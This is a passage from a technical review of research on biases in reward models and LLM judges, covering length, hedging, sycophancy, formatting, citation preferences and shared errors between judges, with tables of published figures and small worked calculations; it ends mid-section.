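The second term discourages training from overwriting what the base model has learned, which could include its biases. In a test with a small Gemma model and 400,000 training pairs, this method also raised the reward model's accuracy on an unfamiliar benchmark from 73.4% to 79.8%. When the researchers instead froze the base model and trained only a new scoring component, the reward model was still right 63.8% of the time on data similar to its training data, compared with 72.1% when they trained the whole model in the ordinary way. A reward model thus seems to inherit useful information about quality as well as biases, and a method that preserves one may preserve the other.

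Christian and colleagues' own training may also have preserved more of the base models than usual, because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. They also used fixed random seeds, so their results don't show how much the gaps would vary from run to run. Itzhak and colleagues found large differences between seeds, which is a reason for caution about any single run.

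### Starting points with their own preference training

A bigger limitation is that both reward models started from instruction-tuned chat models, which Meta and Google had already put through their own preference training. The reward models therefore shared only their last round of preference data. The pretrained-only versions also differ, which shows that the difference began before preference training, but some of the gap between the reward models could still come from the labels the companies used.

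Training reward models from the pretrained-only versions would separate these possibilities. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) showed that this is feasible in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same small dataset, and the best were up to 14% more accurate than a Llama 3 model of similar size. They also trained one from a pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 72.9% on RewardBench, compared with 83.2% for a reward model built on Meta's instruction-tuned version.

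Most of that difference came from safety questions and difficult chat questions. On ordinary chat questions, the two reward models scored 93.9% and 95.3%. Ahrabian and colleagues measured accuracy, not bias, but these scores suggest that a pretrained-only base can produce a reward model good enough to test for bias.

### Honesty and kindness during preference training

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at a trade-off closer to sycophancy. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model sees the expert's real opinion, as a rating from one to five stars, and chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "not amazing".

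The researchers interpreted the choices with a psychological model of polite speech, in which the value of a remark is

U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information measures how well the remark conveys the real opinion, and kindness measures how good that opinion will seem to the listener. Impression measures how well the remark projects the speaker's intended balance between honesty and kindness. The researchers estimated the three weights from a model's choices.

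The researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using two training methods for each combination. The Qwen models put more weight on information than the Llama models did with every dataset and method, and generally less weight on kindness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training, and most of the differences between the base models remained at the end. This resembles the early narrowing and later plateau in the Skywork run.

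The preference data also had an effect. Both base models put more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback and more on kindness after training on HH-RLHF. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model may matter more than the dataset, but their design probably understates the dataset's effect. Of their two training methods, only direct preference optimization learns from each dataset's own labels. The other, a form of reinforcement learning called PPO, took its rewards from ArmoRM regardless of the dataset.

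The PPO runs also show that differences between base models do not always persist. The researchers estimated the balance between kindness and information that each model projects, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). After PPO, all four combinations of base model and dataset ended at about 0.7. After direct preference optimization, the Qwen models were close to 1 and the Llama models were lower. So whether a difference between base models survives can depend on the training method and on what the researchers measure. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the chosen answers before preference training, which they say may have reduced the differences between the base models.

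The results for Qwen show how hard it is to predict one bias from another. In Christian and colleagues' study, the Qwen-based reward model had the strongest preference for words about relationships. In Murthy and colleagues' study, Qwen chat models gave less weight to the listener's feelings than Llama models did. Both findings can be right, because the studies used different models and tasks, but neither is a good basis for predicting whether a Qwen-based judge would favor flattery.

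### Length and hedging

None of these experiments measured a judge's preference for length or confident wording. The base model may matter less for length than for values, because the two answers in a preference pair almost always differ in length, while few pairs compare values such as freedom and love. Training on tens of thousands of pairs gives a reward model many opportunities to replace whatever length preference it inherited. An inherited penalty for hedging might survive more easily, since hedges were rare in the datasets that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined.

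An older experiment gives this argument some support. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models from scratch, changing only the random seed, so the models had different initial weights and saw different samples of the same web text. They then trained reward models from all five on the same preference data.

The reward models were about equally accurate on new pairs similar to their training data, but they disagreed much more about answers unlike those data. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. So even small differences in pretraining can affect a reward model's scores when the preference data don't determine which answer is better.

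However, the reward models also shared some faults. In one example, they all gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user's question. Chat models trained on the combined scores of several reward models still overused formulaic answers, and summarization models became too wordy. These faults appeared despite the differences in pretraining, so they probably came from something the models had in common. The shared preference data are the obvious candidate, but all five base models were also pretrained on the same collection of web text, which may have given them similar biases before preference training.

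## What happens when the preference data change

The reverse experiment keeps the base model fixed and changes the preference data. If a bias comes from pretraining, it should mostly remain. Researchers can make a rough version of this comparison with published reward models, and several groups have retrained judges on altered data.

### Rewarding and penalizing long answers

Fein and colleagues compared five reward models. The oldest is a 2023 model from OpenAssistant that uses DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model. Three belong to Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 series in which different base models were trained on the same preference data. These three use Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fifth comes from AllenAI, a research institute, and also uses Llama 3.1 8B.

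For the length test, a Llama chat model solved each school math problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution and one incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at greater length, averaging 477 words. A good reward model should prefer the correct solution, short or long, to the incorrect one. The last column of the table shows how strongly each model's scores correlated with length on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark.

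| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, wordy correct solution | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the two solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% mostly reflects a preference for length. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy. A correct 477-word answer to a school problem shouldn't score below a wrong answer, though it may deserve a lower score than a short correct one. Some of the drop in their performance could be fair, because the chat model may have introduced mistakes while rewriting.

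The correlation in the last column pools answers to many different prompts, and some kinds of prompt may get both longer answers and higher scores. That could explain why even Skywork-Llama's scores rose with length, which seems to contradict the point above. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute value of the correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models.

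A reward model can also penalize length on one task and reward it on another. Zhou and colleagues tested the same AllenAI model, which gave lower scores to wordy math solutions, on JudgeBiasBench, their benchmark of 12 biases. For stylistic biases, a language model rewrites the worse of two answers to have more of a feature and the better one to have less. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after this rewriting. For length, the AllenAI model's rate was 38.2%, though some of the shortened answers may have lost useful content.

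### How Skywork chose its preference pairs

Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias against wordy solutions to overcorrection by developers who curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Skywork's own paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), gives this explanation little support. It describes a process for finding correct labels, with no step aimed at length.

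Skywork's developers collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They began with their earlier dataset, which was used to train the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Annotators rechecked pairs using written guidelines, search engines and chat models. Language models then labeled more pairs, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

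In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones. They then looked for new pairs similar to those it had found difficult. If the reward model gave the correct answer a probability p of winning, they retrieved k similar pairs:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A wrong prediction therefore added eight new pairs, a low-confidence correct one (p = 0.6) added four, and a high-confidence correct one (p = 0.95) added one. After these rounds, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labeling.

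People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final dataset, but their filtering helped much more than filtering by language models alone. In a test of a single round, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for language models. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines and tools raised it by 3.2. This fits the earlier evidence that raters miss errors when they judge by appearance, although these benchmarks mainly measure accuracy, not bias.

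Better labels can change a style preference even if nobody targets it. If a long, wrong answer used to win because it looked thorough, correcting that label weakens the link between length and winning. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues noticed that reward models tended to learn spurious patterns, such as formatting, when the data mixed pairs with opposite preferences. They describe this finding as under-studied. One possible reason is that conflicting labels cancel out on content, which leaves formatting as the most consistent predictor of which answer wins.

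The new data helped some base models more than others. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the two answers match in style and harder pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The earlier Skywork model on Llama 3.1 8B was right on 74.2% of the matched pairs and 49.3% of the harder ones. The new model on the same base scored 95.0% and 86.5%. But the model trained on the same new data from Qwen3 0.6B scored 78.0% on the matched pairs and 54.8% on the harder ones, a drop almost as large as the earlier Llama model's. This is consistent with the earlier explanation that reward models rely on style when they can't recognize quality.

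### Hedging

Fein and colleagues also tested the five models on hedging, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers to four sets of questions. Ideally, a reward model that can identify the correct answer would rank the direct correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. The table shows how often a wrong answer ranked higher with the hedge than without it, averaged over the four sets, and how much accuracy fell when only the correct answer was hedged.

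| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat direct wrong answer | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 27.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 22.6 points |

All five models usually preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged correct one. The only exception on an individual question set was on PlausibleQA, where the AllenAI model preferred the hedged correct answer 62.6% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

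DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, partly because it was often close to chance and had less room to fall. But the middle column compares two versions of the same wrong answer, so it depends much less on a model's knowledge, and the newer models did worse there too. Whatever removed their bias toward wordy solutions didn't reduce their penalty for expressing doubt. The base models changed along with the data, so the larger penalty may not come from the data.

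Whether Skywork-Llama recognized the correct answer made little difference to how often it preferred the direct version of that answer. In every question set, it preferred the direct version at least 93% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and at least 87% of the time on those it got wrong. A reward model could reasonably prefer a direct answer that it recognizes as correct, but that reason doesn't apply to the questions it got wrong.

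The Skywork curation process includes no step aimed at hedging, and checking labels for correctness might even strengthen the penalty on hedged answers. If hedged answers are more often wrong, accurate labels will make them lose more consistently. Counting hedges in the chosen and rejected answers before and after filtering would test this.

JudgeBiasBench's results are more favorable. In its assertiveness test, where the worse answer sounds confident and the better one does not, Skywork-Llama's bias sensitivity rate was 6.3%, compared with 20.7% for the AllenAI model. The two results can both be right. The JudgeBiasBench answers are full responses that often differ clearly in quality, which can outweigh tone. In Fein and colleagues' test, each answer was a single short statement, so the hedge was a large part of the text the reward model scored. Removing confident wording from an answer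 is also different from adding an admission of doubt.

### Comparing a change of data with a change of base

Three of these models allow a rough comparison of the effects of preference data and base model. Skywork-Llama-8B has the same preference data as Skywork-Qwen-8B but a different base model, and the same base model as AllenAI-Llama-8B but different preference data. The first four rows come from Fein and colleagues and the last three from Zhou and colleagues.

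| Measure | Skywork data, Llama base | Skywork data, Qwen base | AllenAI data, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a wrong user | 0.308 | 0.237 | 0.583 |
| Confidence calibration | 0.350 | 0.182 | 0.271 |
| Accuracy lost to wordiness, points | 7.5 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| Accuracy lost to hedging, points | 27.1 | 23.1 | 22.6 |
| Bias sensitivity, nine biases | 11.4% | 11.4% | 23.3% |
| Bias sensitivity, sycophancy | 13.7% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
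| Bias sensitivity, assertiveness | 6.3% | 7.0% | 20.7% |

In the agreement test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without the suggestion. The table shows how often the model then preferred an answer that agreed with the user. Changing the base model from Llama to Qwen moved this rate by 0.071, while changing the preference data moved it by 0.275. The AllenAI model had the highest rate of the three on all four question sets. Of the two Skywork models, the Llama version had the higher rate on two sets and the Qwen version on the other two.

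To measure confidence calibration, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each model scored highest. They then correlated this choice with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first without the label. A higher correlation means that the model favored high confidence mainly on questions it could answer. On this measure, changing the base model made a larger difference (0.168) than changing the preference data (0.079).

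Agreement with the user therefore seems to depend more on the preference data, and calibration more on the base model. But the evidence is weak, because the paper tests only one model per combination. Its uncertainty intervals cover variation between questions, but not between training runs. The comparison is also incomplete, because it has no model that combines AllenAI's data with a Qwen base. And the apparent effect of the data could come from anything else the two developers did differently, such as their training settings.

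Size alone can produce gaps like these. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Skywork-Qwen-8B share the same data and model family, but the smaller model agreed with wrong users at a rate of 0.431, compared with 0.237 for the larger one, and its calibration was 0.068, compared with 0.182. The difference in agreement is nearly three times the gap between the Llama and Qwen bases.

JudgeBiasBench also includes two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on earlier preference data and the other on newer data. Sensitivity to assertiveness fell from 21.6% with the earlier data to 6.3% with the newer data, and sensitivity to length fell from 22.2% to 15.5%. Sensitivity to sycophancy barely changed (13.6% and 13.7%). Better data can thus reduce some biases while barely affecting others.

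AllenAI also released a reward model trained from the pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B, a kind of starting point that Christian and colleagues didn't test. Its sensitivity rates for assertiveness (20.6%) and sycophancy (18.8%) were within a point of those for the reward model trained from the instruction-tuned version. Meta's instruction tuning and preference training therefore don't seem necessary for these two biases. The rates for concreteness (a preference for specific figures and technical terms) differed more, at 38.2% from the pretrained-only version and 18.9% from the instruction-tuned one, so the starting point can still matter. AllenAI may not have trained both models on exactly the same data.

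### Adding pairs in which the bias loses

Researchers can also keep the same base model and add preference pairs designed to discourage a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained their reward models further on these pairs.

This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The models hadn't favored either feature more than people did, so penalizing these features moved the models away from human judgments.

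A small calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has a list, and the list wins 655 of them. This win rate corresponds to a weight of about 0.64, as it did in the Skywork sample. Adding 310 pairs in which the list always loses lowers the list's win rate to 50% and its weight to zero. Adding 1,000 such pairs instead lowers the win rate to 33% and the weight to about −0.72, so the reward model now penalizes lists more strongly than it favored them before.

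Some of the improvement may have come from examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues added from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data varied. Their test questions for length, structure and jargon also came from Chatbot Arena, so the added examples could have brought the models closer to human preferences even without the new pairs.

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar approach to a judge that reads both answers and writes a verdict, so it is closer to a prompted judge. In each pair of the paper's dataset, which is also part of the Skywork dataset, the worse answer looks better but contains a serious error. In some pairs, a strong model answers a slightly different question, while a weaker model or an existing dataset supplies a correct answer to the original question. In the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus deliberately writes a flawed answer. The researchers discarded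 pairs that two existing judges both got right.

One copy of Llama 3 8B was trained on 268,000 ordinary preference pairs, and another on the same pairs plus OffsetBias. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer when the wrong one had an attractive feature.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on ordinary pairs and OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 23.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% |
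| Invented content | 61.5% | 34.6% | 92.3% |
| All six biases | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% |

Training on ordinary preference data made the judge much better at resisting length bias. This counts against the idea that preference training always increases that bias. However, Llama 3 had already gone through preference training at Meta, and the judge may simply have become better at spotting wrong answers.

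The same data made another problem worse. In the test of invented content, a user asks for something like a summary but forgets to include the text. The better answer points this out, and the worse one summarizes a text that doesn't exist. Accuracy on this test fell from 61.5% to 34.6%. Ordinary preference data may favor answers that attempt a task over answers that ask for clarification, much as Chatbot Arena voters penalize refusals. But the test has only 13 pairs, each shown in both orders, so the judge went from 16 correct verdicts out of 26 to nine.

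OffsetBias may also train judges to reject GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote about 88% of the rejected answers. Park and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. When they used the dataset to modify an existing reward model, FsfairX, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 82.4% on the length test but fell from 91.7% to 58.3% on a test in which the wrong answer repeats familiar knowledge instead of following the instruction.

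Zhou and colleagues ran the most complete comparison. They trained reward models from two base models on three sets of data: ordinary preference pairs, the ordinary pairs plus OffsetBias, and the ordinary pairs plus new "bias-aware" pairs. For many of the new pairs, GPT-4o wrote a rejected answer that contained a subtle error and emphasized a feature such as length or assertiveness. The table shows the overall bias sensitivity rates.

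| Base model | Ordinary pairs | With OffsetBias | With bias-aware pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 29.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

The choice of base model changed the rate by only two or three points, while the bias-aware pairs lowered it by more than 20. The models in the last column also had a different training objective, but this explains little of the improvement. With the original objective, the bias-aware pairs still lowered the Qwen model's rate from 33.3% to 14.4%. They also lowered the rate for a Qwen model that writes out its reasoning and verdict, from 20.7% to 10.8%.

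These results probably overstate how neutral the judges became. In the training pairs and much of the test, the worse answer has the unwanted feature, so a judge can score well by treating the feature as a sign of a bad answer. The judges seem to have done this, because a judge that ignored the features should have been about equally accurate on the original and altered pairs. After bias-aware training, the Qwen reward model was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and 80.5% of the altered ones, and the Llama model was right on 77.2% and 83.7%. Tests in which the better answer has the feature would show whether these judges now penalize good answers for being long or confident.

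### Why removing a bias does not reveal its source

Park and colleagues assume that judges' biases come from pretraining and instruction tuning, and they reduce those biases with preference data. This is consistent, because preference data can remove a bias that came from another source.

Suppose two reward models both give padded answers an extra 0.5 points. One inherited this preference from its base model, and the other learned it from labels. Both now train on new pairs in which the padded answer wins exactly half the time. As in the earlier example about lists, the slope of the training penalty is sigmoid(w) minus the win rate:

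sigmoid(0.5) − 0.5 ≈ 0.12

The slope is the same for both models because it depends only on the current weight and the new labels. Training therefore pushes both weights toward zero at the same rate. In a real model, an inherited preference might be harder to change because it is tied to many other things the model has learned. But we can't tell from successful retraining alone which kind of preference it removed.

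Fein and colleagues even reduced several biases without any new preference training. They compared a reward model's average internal state after wordy answers with its average state after concise ones, and used the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the internal state h of every answer before scoring it:

new h = h − (p · h) p

This correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on wordy correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. A similar correction for hedging nearly eliminated the average loss of accuracy for all the models except DeBERTa, which became slightly more accurate when the correct answer was hedged. The method worked poorly for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. How easily a bias can be removed may therefore depend more on how the model represents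 it than on where it came from.

The fact that a bias persists is also weak evidence about its source. Zhou and colleagues found that length, position and formatting biases persist across many judges, and suggest that pretraining has embedded them deeply. But many preference datasets favor long and formatted answers too, so the length and formatting biases could persist because developers keep training judges on such data.

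A better test would remove the suspected pattern from the preference data before training, rather than add counterexamples afterwards. Zhang and colleagues came close by removing every pair with bold text or lists, and their reward model then had little preference for either. To test hedging, researchers could balance the data so that hedged answers win as often as equally good direct ones, then train a reward model from a base model that has only been pretrained. If the reward model still scored hedged answers lower, those labels could not have caused the penalty.

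## Whether judges trained on similar data share the same biases

If a bias comes from preference labels, every judge trained on those labels should have it, whatever its base model. If it comes from a base model, judges in the same model family should share it, but judges in other families may not. Different families are trained on much of the same public web text, though, so a bias from that text could appear in nearly every judge. A bias from one developer's tuning choices should appear only in that developer's models, unless other developers train on those models' answers or verdicts.

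These predictions overlap in practice. A Llama judge and a Gemma judge could both favor lists because they were pretrained on similar web text, or because both developers used labels from people who like lists.

Two judges can share the direction of a bias but not its size. Both may favor padded answers, for example, but with skew rates of 55% and 95%. They may also make errors on the same items or on different ones. This overlap matters most for a panel of judges, because its members can't correct a mistake they all make. Judges can also make the same errors without any bias if a question is hard for all of them.

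### Formatting and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five prompted judges from four companies on pairs of answers designed to be equally good. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge picked the answer with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it picked the other answer. A judge that picks the answer with the feature in 70% of pairs and the other answer in 30% scores 0.40.

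| Judge | Formatted text over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

All five judges leaned toward formatted text. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the others 73% to 97%. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. The sample is small, but the four judges other than GPT-4o seem to share a bias much stronger than the human one. OpenAI's models are not all as neutral as GPT-4o, since GPT-4 Turbo had a skew rate of 89.5% for bold text in *From Lists to Emojis*.

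The judges did not all prefer longer answers. Claude's score comes from a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, so Claude may be neutral rather than averse to long answers, but the gap between Claude and Llama is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer versions, which may have swayed the two Gemini judges but can't explain Llama's preference for them. In a separate test, the shorter answer was a copy of the longer one cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs.

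In an earlier analysis, all five judges seemed to prefer concise answers, which made them look more alike. That analysis confused an answer's length with its position in the prompt, and the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. The agreement disappeared when Soumik checked which answer was longer, but the paper's list of main claims still includes the earlier result.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, also found that judges differ in how much they favor longer answers. They gave four prompted judges 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, on which 102 researchers had already voted. Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers. Like the researchers, Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge, had almost no length preference.

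The table shows two of the citation effects. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead in the feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | not significant | not significant | −12.8 |

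The four judges prefer varied sources to a similar degree. People lean the same way but less strongly, as we would expect if the judges turn a mild preference into consistent verdicts. However, Skywork strongly penalizes answers with more citations, while Gemma and Qwen do not. Hou and colleagues compared ordinary answers rather than counterfactual pairs, so features they did not measure may explain some of the effects. The researchers could also open the cited sources, but the judges could not.

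Judges share some biases but not others. Newer reward models score some wordy answers lower rather than higher. But all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedging, even though they had different base models and preference data.

### Rankings of words and concepts

Comparing judges on one bias at a time could miss broader similarities. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. They measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the tokens and looked for properties that predicted the similarity.

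Christian and colleagues (2026) found that four properties, each tested alone, predicted how similar two judges were: their base model, developer, number of parameters and position on the RewardBench leaderboard. The base model alone accounted for 27% of the variance. But when the researchers combined the predictors, closeness on the leaderboard accounted for almost all of the effect. In the best-fitting combination, its coefficient was 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the base model.

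The 27% is therefore not the base model's separate contribution. The second result also doesn't show that the base model hardly matters, because models next to each other on the leaderboard often had the same base model and size. The three highest-ranked models in the sample were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the next three on Llama 3.1 8B. Ten models are too few to separate the influences of base model, size and leaderboard position.

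The researchers also compared the models' rankings with a human ranking of about 7,500 things, people and concepts, which came from a website where visitors choose between two items at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. This means that two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a model and the human ranking do so about 65% of the time.

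The reward models resemble one another more than they resemble these visitors. Part of the gap may come from the task, since the visitors saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. But some differences are very large. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among people and, on average, 5,913th among the models, and "Black people" also ranked far lower among the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers caused these differences, because words about sex and identity appear often in rejected answers. If they are right, many models share this bias because their preference data have similar gaps.

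Models with similar overall rankings can still make odd individual choices. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

The same study offers a test of whether shared text produces shared biases. Word frequencies are similar across large collections of English text, so nearly all models could be expected to pick up a preference for common words. The study found this preference to be widespread in its models but not universal. Common words scored higher in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Because positive words are also more common in English, the researchers then controlled for emotional tone. With that control, the effect was significant in only two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

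### Errors on the same questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
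| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Most of this agreement can't come from a shared developer or architecture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, but typical pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time.

The baseline is too low, however, because it assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of errors and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that err independently will then agree

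0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² ≈ 0.54

or 54% of the time, which is close to the HELM figure. A tempting wrong option could mislead models with no training data in common, and people too.

Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to judging, in which twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand, subtracted the human rating from each model's rating, and correlated these differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for typical models from different companies, and having the same developer did not significantly change it.

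Errors in the human ratings could produce much of this correlation, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that judges from different companies share biases. Any error in a human rating enters both models' differences. If the models' own errors are independent and the human errors have twice their variance, the correlation will still be 2/3. Several independent human ratings for each résumé would reduce this problem.

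Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that accounts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they will both be right on 36% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 5.3%, so they will agree on 41.3%. If they actually agree on 65%, their similarity is (0.65 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.40. The researchers' version applies the same idea to the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

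Nine judges then decided whether other models' written answers to exam questions were correct, without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the judged model's accuracy.

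A judge from another company may therefore still be biased. But as with self-preference, much of this effect may come from shared mistakes rather than from favoring similar answers.

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues tested this in 130 models and found a stronger trend among instruction-tuned ones, so training after pretraining may add to the similarity. Wrong answer keys could also contribute, because strong models that all give the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake. Neither study varied the training text, so neither can show how much of the similarity comes from overlapping web data.

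### Training on other models' answers

Developers often train models on text written by other models, which could carry a style or a preference from one family to another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects verdicts. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained-only Mistral model on each set of answers. The three larger models then judged these fine-tuned copies, called students, against one another.

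The preference leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than another judge does. If the students are otherwise evenly matched, the score is the gap between the two win rates. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which could mean that GPT-4o picked its own student 62% of the time and Gemini picked that student 38% of the time. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar for students built on a Qwen model.

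A score of zero means that GPT-4o and Llama agreed about their two students, not that they were unbiased. They could have agreed because both preferred the same style, and the measure detects only differences between the judges' preferences.

The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the answers | Preference leakage score |
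|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

These preferences seem to be quite specific to particular models, differing even between models from one company. Yet they can persist when models are trained on each other's answers over more than one round. When a student model wrote the answers used to train a second student, the original judges still favored the second student from their own side, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the test.

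The judges did this even though they identified their students' answers at a rate close to chance. The answers did contain traces of their source, since a small classifier trained to tell which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. In a later version of the test, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model removed stylistic features from the answers. This supports the view that familiar style can sway a judge without self-recognition.

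Labels transmitted less than answers did. When the students learned only from GPT-4o's and Gemini's preference labels, through direct preference optimization, the score fell to 5.2%. But Li and colleagues measured how the students write and did not use them as judges. A model could learn another model's preferences from its labels without learning to write like it. Labels influence reward models more directly than answers do. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and ArmoRM labeled most of the Skywork data, so reward models from different families can pick up the same machine labeler's quirks.

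Fein and colleagues found that reward models also systematically score answers higher or lower depending on how closely the writing resembles a particular language model's. Their simple correction to the reward model's internal state worked on the length and hedging biases but not on this one. They also cite a finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models, on average, rank answers from models that share their base model slightly higher.

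### Why averaging judges does not remove a shared bias

Developers sometimes combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Whether this works depends on what the judges share. Suppose a panel compares a padded answer with an equally good plain one, and each judge's score difference has two parts:

score difference = shared bias + the judge's own error

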